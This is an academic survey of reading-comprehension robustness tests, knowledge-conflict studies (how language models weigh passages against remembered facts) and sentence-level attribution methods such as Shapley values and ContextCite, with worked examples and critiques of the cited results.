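Retraining on edited passages helped some models more than others. On the first challenge set, DeBERTa-large improved from 78.5 to 81.5 on the edited passages and lost less than a point on the originals. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gained 4.3 points on the edited passages but lost 7.0 on the originals. The gap between its two scores narrowed, which made it appear more robust, but more than half of that change came from doing worse on the originals.

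### Inserting "almost"

An edit that changes the correct answer tests for overstability. Replacing the answer with another name would do this, but it also makes the passage conflict with what a language model remembers. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) avoids this conflict by using reports of invented football matches.

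In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins later scored from 23 metres. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Daniel. In the edited report, Daniel "almost curled in" a goal, so the answer becomes Collins. Other edits use phrases such as "was prevented from" or "lacked the nerve to". A program generated the reports from templates, so Schlegel and colleagues knew the effect of every edit without checking it by hand.

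A model trained on Wikipedia passages might fail on these reports for reasons unrelated to "almost", perhaps because it has never had to compare distances. Each of the 4,200 test items therefore has a third version, the control, in which the edited sentence is missing altogether. The correct answer in the control is the same as in the edited version, here Collins. If *B*, *I* and *C* are the sets of items that a model answers correctly in the original, edited and control versions, its score is

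$$\text{DICE} = \frac{|B \cap I \cap C|}{|B \cap C|}$$

DICE (Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation) is the share of edited reports that the model gets right, counting only items where it got both the original and the control right. A model that correctly answers Daniel from the original and Collins from the control can evidently compare the distances, so a wrong answer on the edited version is probably due to the edit.

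Schlegel and colleagues trained twelve models on each of four datasets. The average DICE score was 19 percent and the best was 40 percent. ALBERT-xxlarge had an F1 of 94.4 on SQuAD but a DICE score of 29 percent. People answered correctly on 87 percent of a sample of 100 edited reports. In 82 percent of their failures, the models gave the original answer, as if the inserted words were not there.

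BERT can learn to handle these words. After training on 12,000 pairs of original and edited reports, it answered correctly on 79 percent of new edited reports and had a DICE score of 98. Some of this performance comes from regularities in the templates, because a version trained with the question words hidden still answered correctly on 28 percent of the edited reports, twice the rate expected from guessing among answers of the right type.

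Ordinary training data does little to teach a model the difference made by the adverbs that Schlegel and colleagues inserted. These adverbs occur in 5 to 22 percent of the training passages, depending on the dataset. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions where such an expression was close to the answer, and it changed the correct answer in only one. In 4 percent, the listed answer did not take the expression into account, so the data sometimes rewarded models for ignoring it.

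### Contrast sets and consistency

Template-generated reports are less varied than real passages. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit existing test examples by hand. A contrast set is a group of examples that differ slightly from one original, usually with different correct answers. The editors knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, so that the edits would not target the quirks of one system.

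One of their pairs comes from a dataset about the order of events. In the original, Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" she was picked as an astronaut, so the picking came first. The edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order.

A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every example in it right, including the original. This is stricter than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 originals and 80 of their 100 edited versions correctly. If the 20 errors in each half fall on the same pairs, it gets 80 pairs completely right. If they fall on different pairs, 40 pairs contain an error and only 60 are completely right. In general, with accuracies *a* and *b* on the two halves, the joint accuracy *J* satisfies

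$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \le J \le \min(a,b)$$

If success on the original and success on the edited version were independent, *J* would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. A model that gets every original right and never changes its answers after the edits would have an average accuracy of 50 percent and a consistency of 0.

The table shows results for the five reading datasets among the ten that Gardner and colleagues edited. Quoref questions require working out what pronouns and other expressions refer to, ROPES questions require applying a described cause and effect to a new situation, and MC-TACO questions are about the timing and frequency of events. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO.

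| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Each ROPES set pairs one original with one edited example, so the arithmetic applies directly. If the model did as well on the originals in these pairs as on the whole test, its consistency could have been as high as 32.5%, and would be expected to be 15.5% if its successes on the two versions were unrelated. It was 17.6%, so getting the original right was hardly a sign that the model would also get the edited version right. Consistency is not comparable between datasets, however, because the sets differ in size. BoolQ has nearly five edited examples for each original, and a model has to get all of them right.

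The edited examples were somewhat harder for people too. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 95.2 on the Quoref originals and 88.4 on the edited versions, a loss of 6.8 points compared with the model's 15.1. On ROPES they lost 3.0 points and the model lost 15.2.

For DROP, the editors added reasoning steps to some questions and changed the order of events in others. The model's F1 was 67.5 on the first group and 47.3 on the second. Gardner and colleagues had noticed that DROP's questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. A model that relied on this pattern would do worst when the order changed, even if the question became no more complicated.

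### Deleting words from the question

Experimenters can also edit the question and leave the passage unchanged. If the model gives the same answer after the edits make the question meaningless, it did not need the question's meaning to choose that answer.

Input reduction, introduced by Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removes as many question words as possible while keeping the model's answer exactly the same. The importance of word *i* is the drop in the probability of the original answer *y* when that word is missing from the question *x*:

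$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and continues until any further deletion would change the answer. Running the model again with each word removed is slow, so Feng and colleagues estimated the importance of all the words at once from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each word's vector would affect the output. They also used beam search, which follows several promising orders of deletion in parallel, to find the shortest question that kept the same answer.

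On SQuAD, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla money to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still chose the experiments, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's F1 fell from 80.6 on full questions to 31.7 on reduced ones.

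In a longer example, the passage covers two football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos". The question then no longer specified a team, but the model still answered Stanford University with about the same confidence. It may have matched "practice" to the statement that the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, since the passage says that the Panthers "used" a practice facility. This example is more informative than a question reduced to "did", because the shortened question still reads almost normally and the passage offers a second plausible answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* also reports, using attribution scores, that models often give very little weight to important question words.

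Some short fragment of the question is usually enough for the model, but an arbitrary fragment is not. Input reduction searches for the particular words that preserve each answer. When Sen and Saffari instead kept only the first word of each question, whatever it was, F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell to 22.8.

Feng and colleagues think the confidence stays high because training never gives a model a reason to lower it on meaningless questions. They continued training the model with an extra term in its objective:

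$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. The second rewards high entropy *H*, or probability spread over many answers, on reduced questions *x̃*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two sums. After training with this objective, the average length of a reduced question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The model needed more of the question than before, but often still less than half of it.

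### Replacing words in the question

A fragment like "did" has no obvious correct response, so Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for complete questions that have a different answer or none. They attacked BERT-large, which could abstain from answering because it was trained on SQuAD 2.0.

1. The search replaces a name in the question with another of the same type, or a word with another of the same part of speech. It draws the replacements at random from lists of thousands taken from Wikipedia.
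2. It runs the model on each altered question. If one of them gives the original answer a higher probability than the original question did, the attack has succeeded and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the five best candidates and makes another replacement in each, up to a fixed number of rounds.

One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT gave the answer "San Mateo" a probability of 0.98 when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, and 0.99 when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

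Replacing names succeeded on 54.7 percent of the questions, with up to six rounds and 256 candidates per replacement, and replacing other words succeeded on up to 95 percent. Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of the successful attacks and found that 84 percent of the name replacements and 51 percent of the word replacements produced a well-formed question that should have changed the answer. The rest were ungrammatical, incoherent or still had the same answer. Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid questions gives about 46 percent for names and 48 percent for other words, so the two attacks are closer in effectiveness than the original success rates suggest.

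For 34 percent of the questions, a single replacement chosen from 32 random names was enough to cause a failure. Many of these failures are therefore not rare, though a search through thousands of alternatives might also find very rare ones.

"What" questions made up 42.1 percent of the questions that were successfully attacked and 56.4 percent of the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "what" questions are harder to attack because they restrict the type of answer less than "where" or "when" questions do, so the model has to use more of the question.

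They tried two remedies. Data augmentation adds questions with randomly replaced names to the training data and labels them unanswerable. Adversarial training does the same with replacements found by the search. The attack rates in the table are for attacks that replace names.

| Training | Successful attacks | F1, answerable questions | Correct refusals, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
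| SQuAD 2.0 only | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% |
| With data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7% |
| With adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1% |

Data augmentation prevented more attacks, and Welbl and colleagues consider it the better defence. But it lowered performance on answerable questions by almost 5 points, so part of its advantage may come from the model abstaining more often.

That tendency can't explain why F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent, where every question has an answer. The training data contained no added sentences. Augmentation also helped when the training passages had only one possible answer of the right type and the test passages had several. F1 on questions with numerical answers rose from 48.0 to 58.9. A control model trained without this restriction scored 80.5, so augmentation recovered about a third of the loss.

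RoBERTa, trained on the same data, was vulnerable on 34.5 percent of questions. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7 percent of those questions, so better pretraining reduced the problem but did not remove it.

These rates may not hold for current language models. The Wikipedia revisions don't show whether they do, because those edits were meant to preserve the answer. Majmudar and Filatova's puzzles are more relevant, since GPT-5.4 never began to abstain when they deleted an example that some questions needed. But a model that doesn't respond to a missing example might still respond to the word "almost".

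## Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Schlegel and colleagues used invented football matches so that a model's memory could not interfere with its reading. A substitution test deliberately creates that interference by taking a fact the model already knows and changing it in the passage.

1. The model answers the question without a passage. The experimenter keeps the question only if the answer shows that the model knows the fact.
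2. The experimenter replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name of the same type.
3. The model answers again with the edited passage, and the experimenter counts how often it gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

If "Vienna" replaced "Prague" in the Tesla passage, a model that answered "Vienna" would have used the passage. A model that still answered "Prague" would probably have used its parametric memory, but it could also have used clues in the rest of the passage that point to Prague.

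### Readers that learned the answers in training

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the edit. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaces that answer in the passage with the answer to another question in the same dataset. In one example, the edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". When the researchers read a sample of edited passages, they picked out the expected answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the originals.

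They summarize a model's behavior with the memorization ratio. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share on which it gives the substitute, the ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and some other answer to 30. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 0.29. This leaves out the 30 other answers, so a model with 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 others would also get 0.29. This is a problem for Longpre and colleagues' results, because their main model seldom gave the substitute more than half the time. When they sorted 40 of its other answers by hand, nearly half were not in the passage.

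That model was T5, a language model that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Its memorization ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its training data and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. The lower ratio is weak evidence that the model favors the passage over its memory, because it may have had no remembered answers to the new questions. The researchers kept every question that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and did not check whether it could answer without one.

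On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant. A reader that often trains on passages without the answer learns to answer from something other than the passage. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly removed the effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions for a reader trained with several passages per question.

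Adding edited passages to T5's training data lowered its ratio on familiar questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy on unedited passages rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent for new questions but fell from 70.9 to 64.9 percent for the training questions. The drop in accuracy makes sense if the model had been answering some of the training questions from memory.

### Fluent counter-evidence

Replacing one name in a passage can make the passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this text, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

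Xie and colleagues built conflicts from what each model remembered. Each of eight language models first answered a question without a passage and wrote a supporting text from memory. ChatGPT then wrote a passage arguing for a different answer. The researchers dropped a question if either text failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer when shown its own supporting text. In the final test, the model chose between its remembered answer, the answer ChatGPT had argued for, and "uncertain".

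All eight models mostly followed the fluent passages, but they often kept their remembered answers when Xie and colleagues only swapped the name. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, the memorization ratio with two fluent counter-passages was 3.0 percent for Llama2-70B, 8.9 percent for GPT-4, and 15.8 percent for PaLM 2, the highest. Results varied more on a second dataset, of yes/no questions that need several facts, where Vicuna-7B's ratio was 44.9 percent.

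The models kept their remembered answers much more often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting those answers. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA rose to 65.4 percent. With two passages for the counter-answer and one for the remembered answer, it was still 50.3 percent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The name is a little harsh when each answer has one passage, since a person who sees two conflicting sources also tends to believe the one that agrees with what they know.

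Shortening the passages gives better evidence of a bias toward the familiar answer. ChatGPT chose the counter-answer 56.7 percent of the time when it had a full passage for each side. Reducing the counter-passage to its bare answer lowered this to 18.8 percent, but reducing the passage for the familiar answer instead left it at 54.9 percent. The model depended more on a supporting argument for the unfamiliar answer than for the familiar one.

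The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. The smaller Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3 percent when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8 percent when it came second. GPT-4's ratio barely changed.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

The memorization ratio is a single number for a whole model, and it covers only passages that contradict what the model remembers. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) define one score for each passage and another for each question. Both scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible answers.

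The persuasion score of a passage *c* for a question *q* measures how far the passage moves those probabilities from their average over all passages:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score, weighted by how likely each passage is:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

Suppose half the passages about Tesla say that he moved to Prague and half say Vienna. Given a Prague passage, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Prague and 0.1 to Vienna. Given a Vienna passage, it assigns 0.3 to Prague and 0.7 to Vienna. The averages are 0.6 for Prague and 0.4 for Vienna. The persuasion scores are 0.23 nats for the Prague passage and 0.18 nats for the Vienna passage, and the question's susceptibility is 0.21 nats. A susceptibility of 0 would mean that no passage changed the probabilities.

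Susceptibility measures context reliance almost directly, but neither it nor the persuasion score measures whether the model treated the passage as true. In the example, the passage that supports the model's most probable answer has the higher persuasion score. A passage would also score high if it made the model answer "Chicago" for no good reason, and low if it repeated a fact the model firmly remembers.

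Du and colleagues tested how the scores relate to a model's answers, using 122 kinds of fact and Pythia, a family of small open models. For open-ended questions, passages whose answer the model gave had significantly higher persuasion scores in 59 percent of the kinds of fact. For yes/no questions, the figure was only 34 percent. In the one model they examined closely, familiar entities had lower susceptibility scores than obscure ones. The scores also depend on which passages the experimenter includes. Du and colleagues used 600 short statements, built from templates, for each kind of fact.

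### Capital cities on 31 models

In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested small language models with prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital. One prompt says that the capital of Poland is London and asks, "What is the capital of Poland?" The models gave the remembered answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated this on 31 open models from four families, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also tested five other relations, such as the sport an athlete plays and the author of a book.

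Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with an overall rank correlation of 0.53 between size and this tendency. Part of this correlation probably arises because small models have no answer to remember. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors, and the GPT-2 models and all but the largest Pythia models could not name a single book's author without a passage. Fairly small models already had good knowledge of capitals and official languages, where the correlations were the weakest of the six, at 0.48 and 0.43.

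The frequency effect appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital for 10.9 percent of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5 percent of those about the most-mentioned tenth. Qwen3-14B showed no effect, but it almost never gave the remembered capital for any country, so the rate could hardly vary with frequency. Its base version, Qwen3-Base-14B, is a better counterexample because it gave the remembered capital about a quarter of the time for both rarely and frequently mentioned countries. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with much more training data may store even rare facts firmly. They also had to estimate frequency from general text, because the training data of most of these models are not public.

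Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on how often models gave remembered answers. Averaged over the six relations, it lowered the rate by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The rates may be different in ordinary use, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the usual chat formatting and limited answers to ten tokens, which leaves a reasoning model no space to reason.

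They also inserted unrelated text between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens about plant cells, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. The same text lowered the rate by 28.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 percentage points for the 3B base version of Ministral-3. The paper does not explain why the effects were opposite.

The wording of the question mattered most. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0 percent of the time with the question-and-answer format, but 95.0 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country. The largest wording effect is given as 80 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 95 in its main text. The 80 seems to be left over from a first experiment on Pythia alone, which found swings of at least that size. The 95 comes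 from extending the test to all 31 models.

Such a swing is somewhat reasonable, because "of course" suggests that what follows is common knowledge, and a person might also take it as a cue to ignore the odd claim about London. But the result means that a memorization ratio measured with one wording can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

### Stating an answer before reading

In the preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, independent researcher Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five much more recent commercial models on 450 PopQA questions. The questions were divided into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

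In the first condition, the prompt contained one contradicting sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation already contained the question and the model's earlier answer, and a new message added the contradicting sentence and repeated the question. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, least-viewed subjects | After its own answer, most-viewed subjects |
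|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having already committed to an answer. However, the second message also began with the words "New source disagrees", which were absent from the first condition. The lone sentence in that condition should have carried the same warning, since wording strongly affected Fouilhé and colleagues' models. DeepSeek also kept its own answer less often than its drop suggests, because on about a quarter of the questions it gave neither that answer nor the false one.

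The effect of popularity is large for every model except Gemini, but popularity itself may not be the cause. Without the sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, and the study kept all 450, including those the models got wrong. Models usually answer questions about popular subjects more accurately, so the groups probably differ in how often a model had a correct answer for the sentence to contradict. In a related condition, Llama adopted the false answer on 83.0 percent of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had got right.

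The scoring matches strings of at least six letters, so it can miss a short surname. GPT-5.5 adopts the false answer 71.0 percent of the time for the most-viewed subjects and 94.6 percent for the least-viewed, but the safety discussion mistakenly uses the higher figure in its warning about well-known facts.

### Whether coherence explains the disagreement

Jeripity Venkata also claims to reconcile the findings of Longpre and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues. In his summary, models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time in the first study and followed it about 96 percent of the time in the second. He argues that the difference comes from how coherent the passages were.

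There is good evidence that the kind of passage affects how often models follow it. Xie and colleagues had already compared passages with swapped names to fluent passages on the same eight models, and the models followed the fluent ones far more often. In all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, replacing a short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the rate of following it, by 19 points in the median model.

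But coherence can't be the whole explanation. With the same kind of name swap, Longpre and colleagues' ratios ranged from 1.5 percent to at least 50 percent, depending on the model's size and whether it had been trained on the question. Their reading models had learned the answers to specific questions, often alongside unhelpful passages, while Xie and colleagues' models had not had that training. The 47 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Longpre and colleagues' main results.

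Fluent passages also differ from edited ones in ways besides coherence. For example, the passage Xie and colleagues use to argue that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France names the town twice and cites a government website. Repetition alone can strongly affect a model's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it 85 to 97 percent of the time.

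Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that his experiments do not vary coherence. Isolating its effect would require comparing two passages of the same length that mention the new answer equally often, one with the old clues left in and one with every clue changed to fit the new answer. Another of the contradictions the paper sets out to resolve seems to be a citation error. The paper contrasts Xie and colleagues with a 2024 paper, but that paper's entry in the reference list has the identification number of Xie and colleagues' paper.

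### Errors of 20 years and 200 years

In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied how wrong passages were by changing the years in them by 20 to 200 years and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They first asked the model each question 32 times without a passage and called a fact highly known if the model answered correctly at least 85 percent of the time.

As the error grew, the models quickly stopped accepting the altered year for facts they knew well. For facts they knew weakly or not at all, they accepted the passage's year more than 70 percent of the time, even when it was wrong by 200 years. GPT-4o gave the correct year for 23.3 percent of all questions when the error was 20 years and 61.7 percent when it was 200 years. Llama 3.3-70B improved only from 5.0 to 15.0 percent.

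Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 50.0 percent of the questions in the 200-year group correctly. It therefore did better with a badly wrong passage than with none, and so did Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each group seems to have had only 60 questions, so this could be chance. Or the unedited part of the passage may have helped the models find or recall the right year, in which case they rejected the false year partly because of what they read.

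Zhou and colleagues also tried to make models less likely to accept what a passage says by having two copies of a model debate whether it was reliable, with only one copy given the passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.3 to 54.5 percent with altered passages but fell from 99.3 to 94.7 percent with correct ones.

### When the passage should win

Fouilhé and colleagues point out that Spain replaced Argentina as football world champions by winning the 2026 final. A model trained before the match should accept a passage that reports the result but not a false report planted among its search results, even though the two might look exactly alike.

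Conflict tests often mix questions the model remembers correctly with questions it remembers incorrectly. Without a passage, GPT-4 answered 48.7 percent of Xie and colleagues' PopQA questions incorrectly. When the remembered answer was wrong, the counter-passage argued for the correct one, so following it improved the answer. The memorization ratio counts this the same as abandoning a correct answer for a false one.

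Instructions can determine whether a model follows the document or its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata gave his five models 100 questions, each with a sentence that contradicted what they remembered, and told them to use only the document. All five followed it essentially every time. He then told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The share of answers that followed the document fell to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for Claude, 12 percent for Gemini, 51 percent for Llama and 71 percent for DeepSeek. These percentages apparently exclude answers that matched neither source, and would range from about 5 to 63 percent if every question were counted. Gemini had followed the contradicting sentence in every earlier condition, so it evidently did so by default and not because it was unable to answer from its own knowledge.

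According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was meant to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when a highly plausible document contradicted that knowledge.

Even when a model should follow the passage, one that often does so may only be copying from it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" to denials such as "The capital of Poland is not London", and had each model choose between the real capital and the other city. Pythia-160M picked the other city 96 percent of the time after the original statement and 97 percent of the time after the denial. Pythia-12B picked it 51 percent of the time after the original statement and 9 percent after the denial. A test that used only the original statements would make the smaller model look more faithful to the passage.

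## Scoring which parts of the passage an answer depends on

Most of the experiments so far edit many passages in the same way and report an average. Finding where one particular answer came from instead requires a number for each sentence of one passage, called an attribution score. The simplest scores come from a single deletion, and others combine many deletions or use gradients.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sentences that cause a response from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence caused the answer, even if nothing in the passage supports it. The scores in this section measure causes, so a misleading sentence from AddSent should get a high score when a model takes its answer from it.

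### Deleting one sentence

Leave-one-out scoring deletes each sentence in turn and records how much less likely the original response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of sentence *s<sub>i</sub>* as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where *R* is the response, *Q* the question and *C* the passage. The response stays fixed throughout. The model does not write a new answer after each deletion, and the experimenter only computes how probable the original words would have been. A score of 0.69 means that the deletion halves this probability, and a negative score means that it raises it.

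A passage of *d* sentences takes *d* + 1 runs of the model, one with the full passage and one with each sentence deleted. The experimenter also needs a model that returns the probability of a given text. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction on question words in input reduction.

### Two sentences that each suffice

Leave-one-out fails when the passage contains the same evidence twice. Suppose sentence A reports that Tesla left Gospić for Prague, and sentence B, invented for this example, reports that he was living in Prague by that spring. The model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero, although the answer depends heavily on having at least one of them.

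The Shapley value avoids this by also considering passages from which other sentences are missing. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. If *f*(*S*) is the probability of the response when the passage contains only the sentences in the set *S*, and *N* is the set of all *d* sentences, the value of sentence *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

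A sentence's value is the average amount it adds when the sentences are put into an empty passage one at a time, in random order. The fraction is the chance that exactly the sentences in *S* come before sentence *i*, and the bracket is what sentence *i* then adds. In the example, A adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. B's value is also 0.4, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

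However, the Shapley value can't distinguish two sentences that each suffice from two that are both necessary. If the probability stayed at 0.1 until both sentences were present, A would add nothing when it came first and 0.8 when it came second, which again averages to 0.4. Leave-one-out separates the two cases, because each sentence scores 0 when either suffices and 0.8 when both are necessary, so it is useful to compute both measures.

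Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the passage's sentences. That takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> runs for *d* sentences, or more than a million for 20. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

A linear surrogate is a simple formula fitted to the results of many deletions. It predicts the probability as

$$\hat f(v) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

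where *v<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if sentence *j* is present and 0 if it is not. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the sentence's score. Fitting this formula to the four possible passages in the example, with equal importance for each, gives weights of 0.4 and an intercept *b* of 0.3. The surrogate then predicts 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. No probability can be 1.1, so the poor fit reveals that the sentences do not contribute independently.

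The weights match the Shapley values here only because there are two sentences. If ten sentences could each support the answer on its own, each would have a Shapley value of 0.08 but a surrogate weight of only about 0.0016. A random half of the passage nearly always contains at least one of the other nine, so adding the tenth rarely matters.

Integrated gradients replace deletion with a gradual change from an uninformative baseline input *x′* to the real input *x*. The score of input *i* is

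$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where *F* is the probability of the answer. The inputs are the numbers in the word vectors, so a word's score is the sum over its vector. The scores add up to the difference between the probabilities at the real input and at the baseline.

To see why the gradient is integrated, let *a* and *b* be the degrees to which sentences A and B are present in the example, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Suppose the probability is 0.1 + 0.8(*a* + *b* − *ab*), which agrees with all four passages. When *a* and *b* are both 1, changing *a* slightly has no effect, so the ordinary gradient is zero, like the leave-one-out score. As *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each sentence falls from 0.8 to 0, and integrating it gives each sentence a score of 0.4. In a real network, the intermediate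 inputs are blends of word vectors that correspond to no text, so the scores also depend on how the network treats these blends.

| Score | What it measures | Model calls for *d* sentences | Access needed | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of deleting this sentence alone | *d* + 1 | Probability of a given response | 0 each |
| Shapley value | Average gain from adding the sentence, over all orders | 2<sup>*d*</sup>, or fewer by sampling | Probability of a given response | 0.4 each |
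| Linear surrogate | Average effect of the sentence across random deletions | Chosen by the experimenter | Probability of a given response | 0.4 each |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from a baseline to the real input | One gradient per step along the path | The network's weights | 0.4 each, with the dials above |

### ContextCite and random deletions

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built, fits a linear surrogate to one response at a time.

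1. It splits the passage into sentences.
2. It makes a number of shortened passages, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. It runs the model on each shortened passage and records the probability *p* of the original response, converted to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Logits have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear formula better.
4. It fits the weights with LASSO, a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
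5. It reports the weights as the sentences' scores.

If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the logit for the *i*-th of *n* shortened passages, LASSO chooses the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

with *λ* set to 0.01. The method can also score a single statement in a longer response, by using the probability of that statement given the response up to that point. Scoring further statements needs no new runs.

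Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 shortened passages were usually enough, though they also tried 64, 128 and 256. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence passage about Antarctica, in which two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect. Normally, 32 results would be too few to estimate 98 weights, but most of the weights here are close to zero. In that case, theory requires a number of runs proportional to *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that matter and *d* is the total number of sentences. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the length of the longest article they used, raises log *d* by less than 50%.

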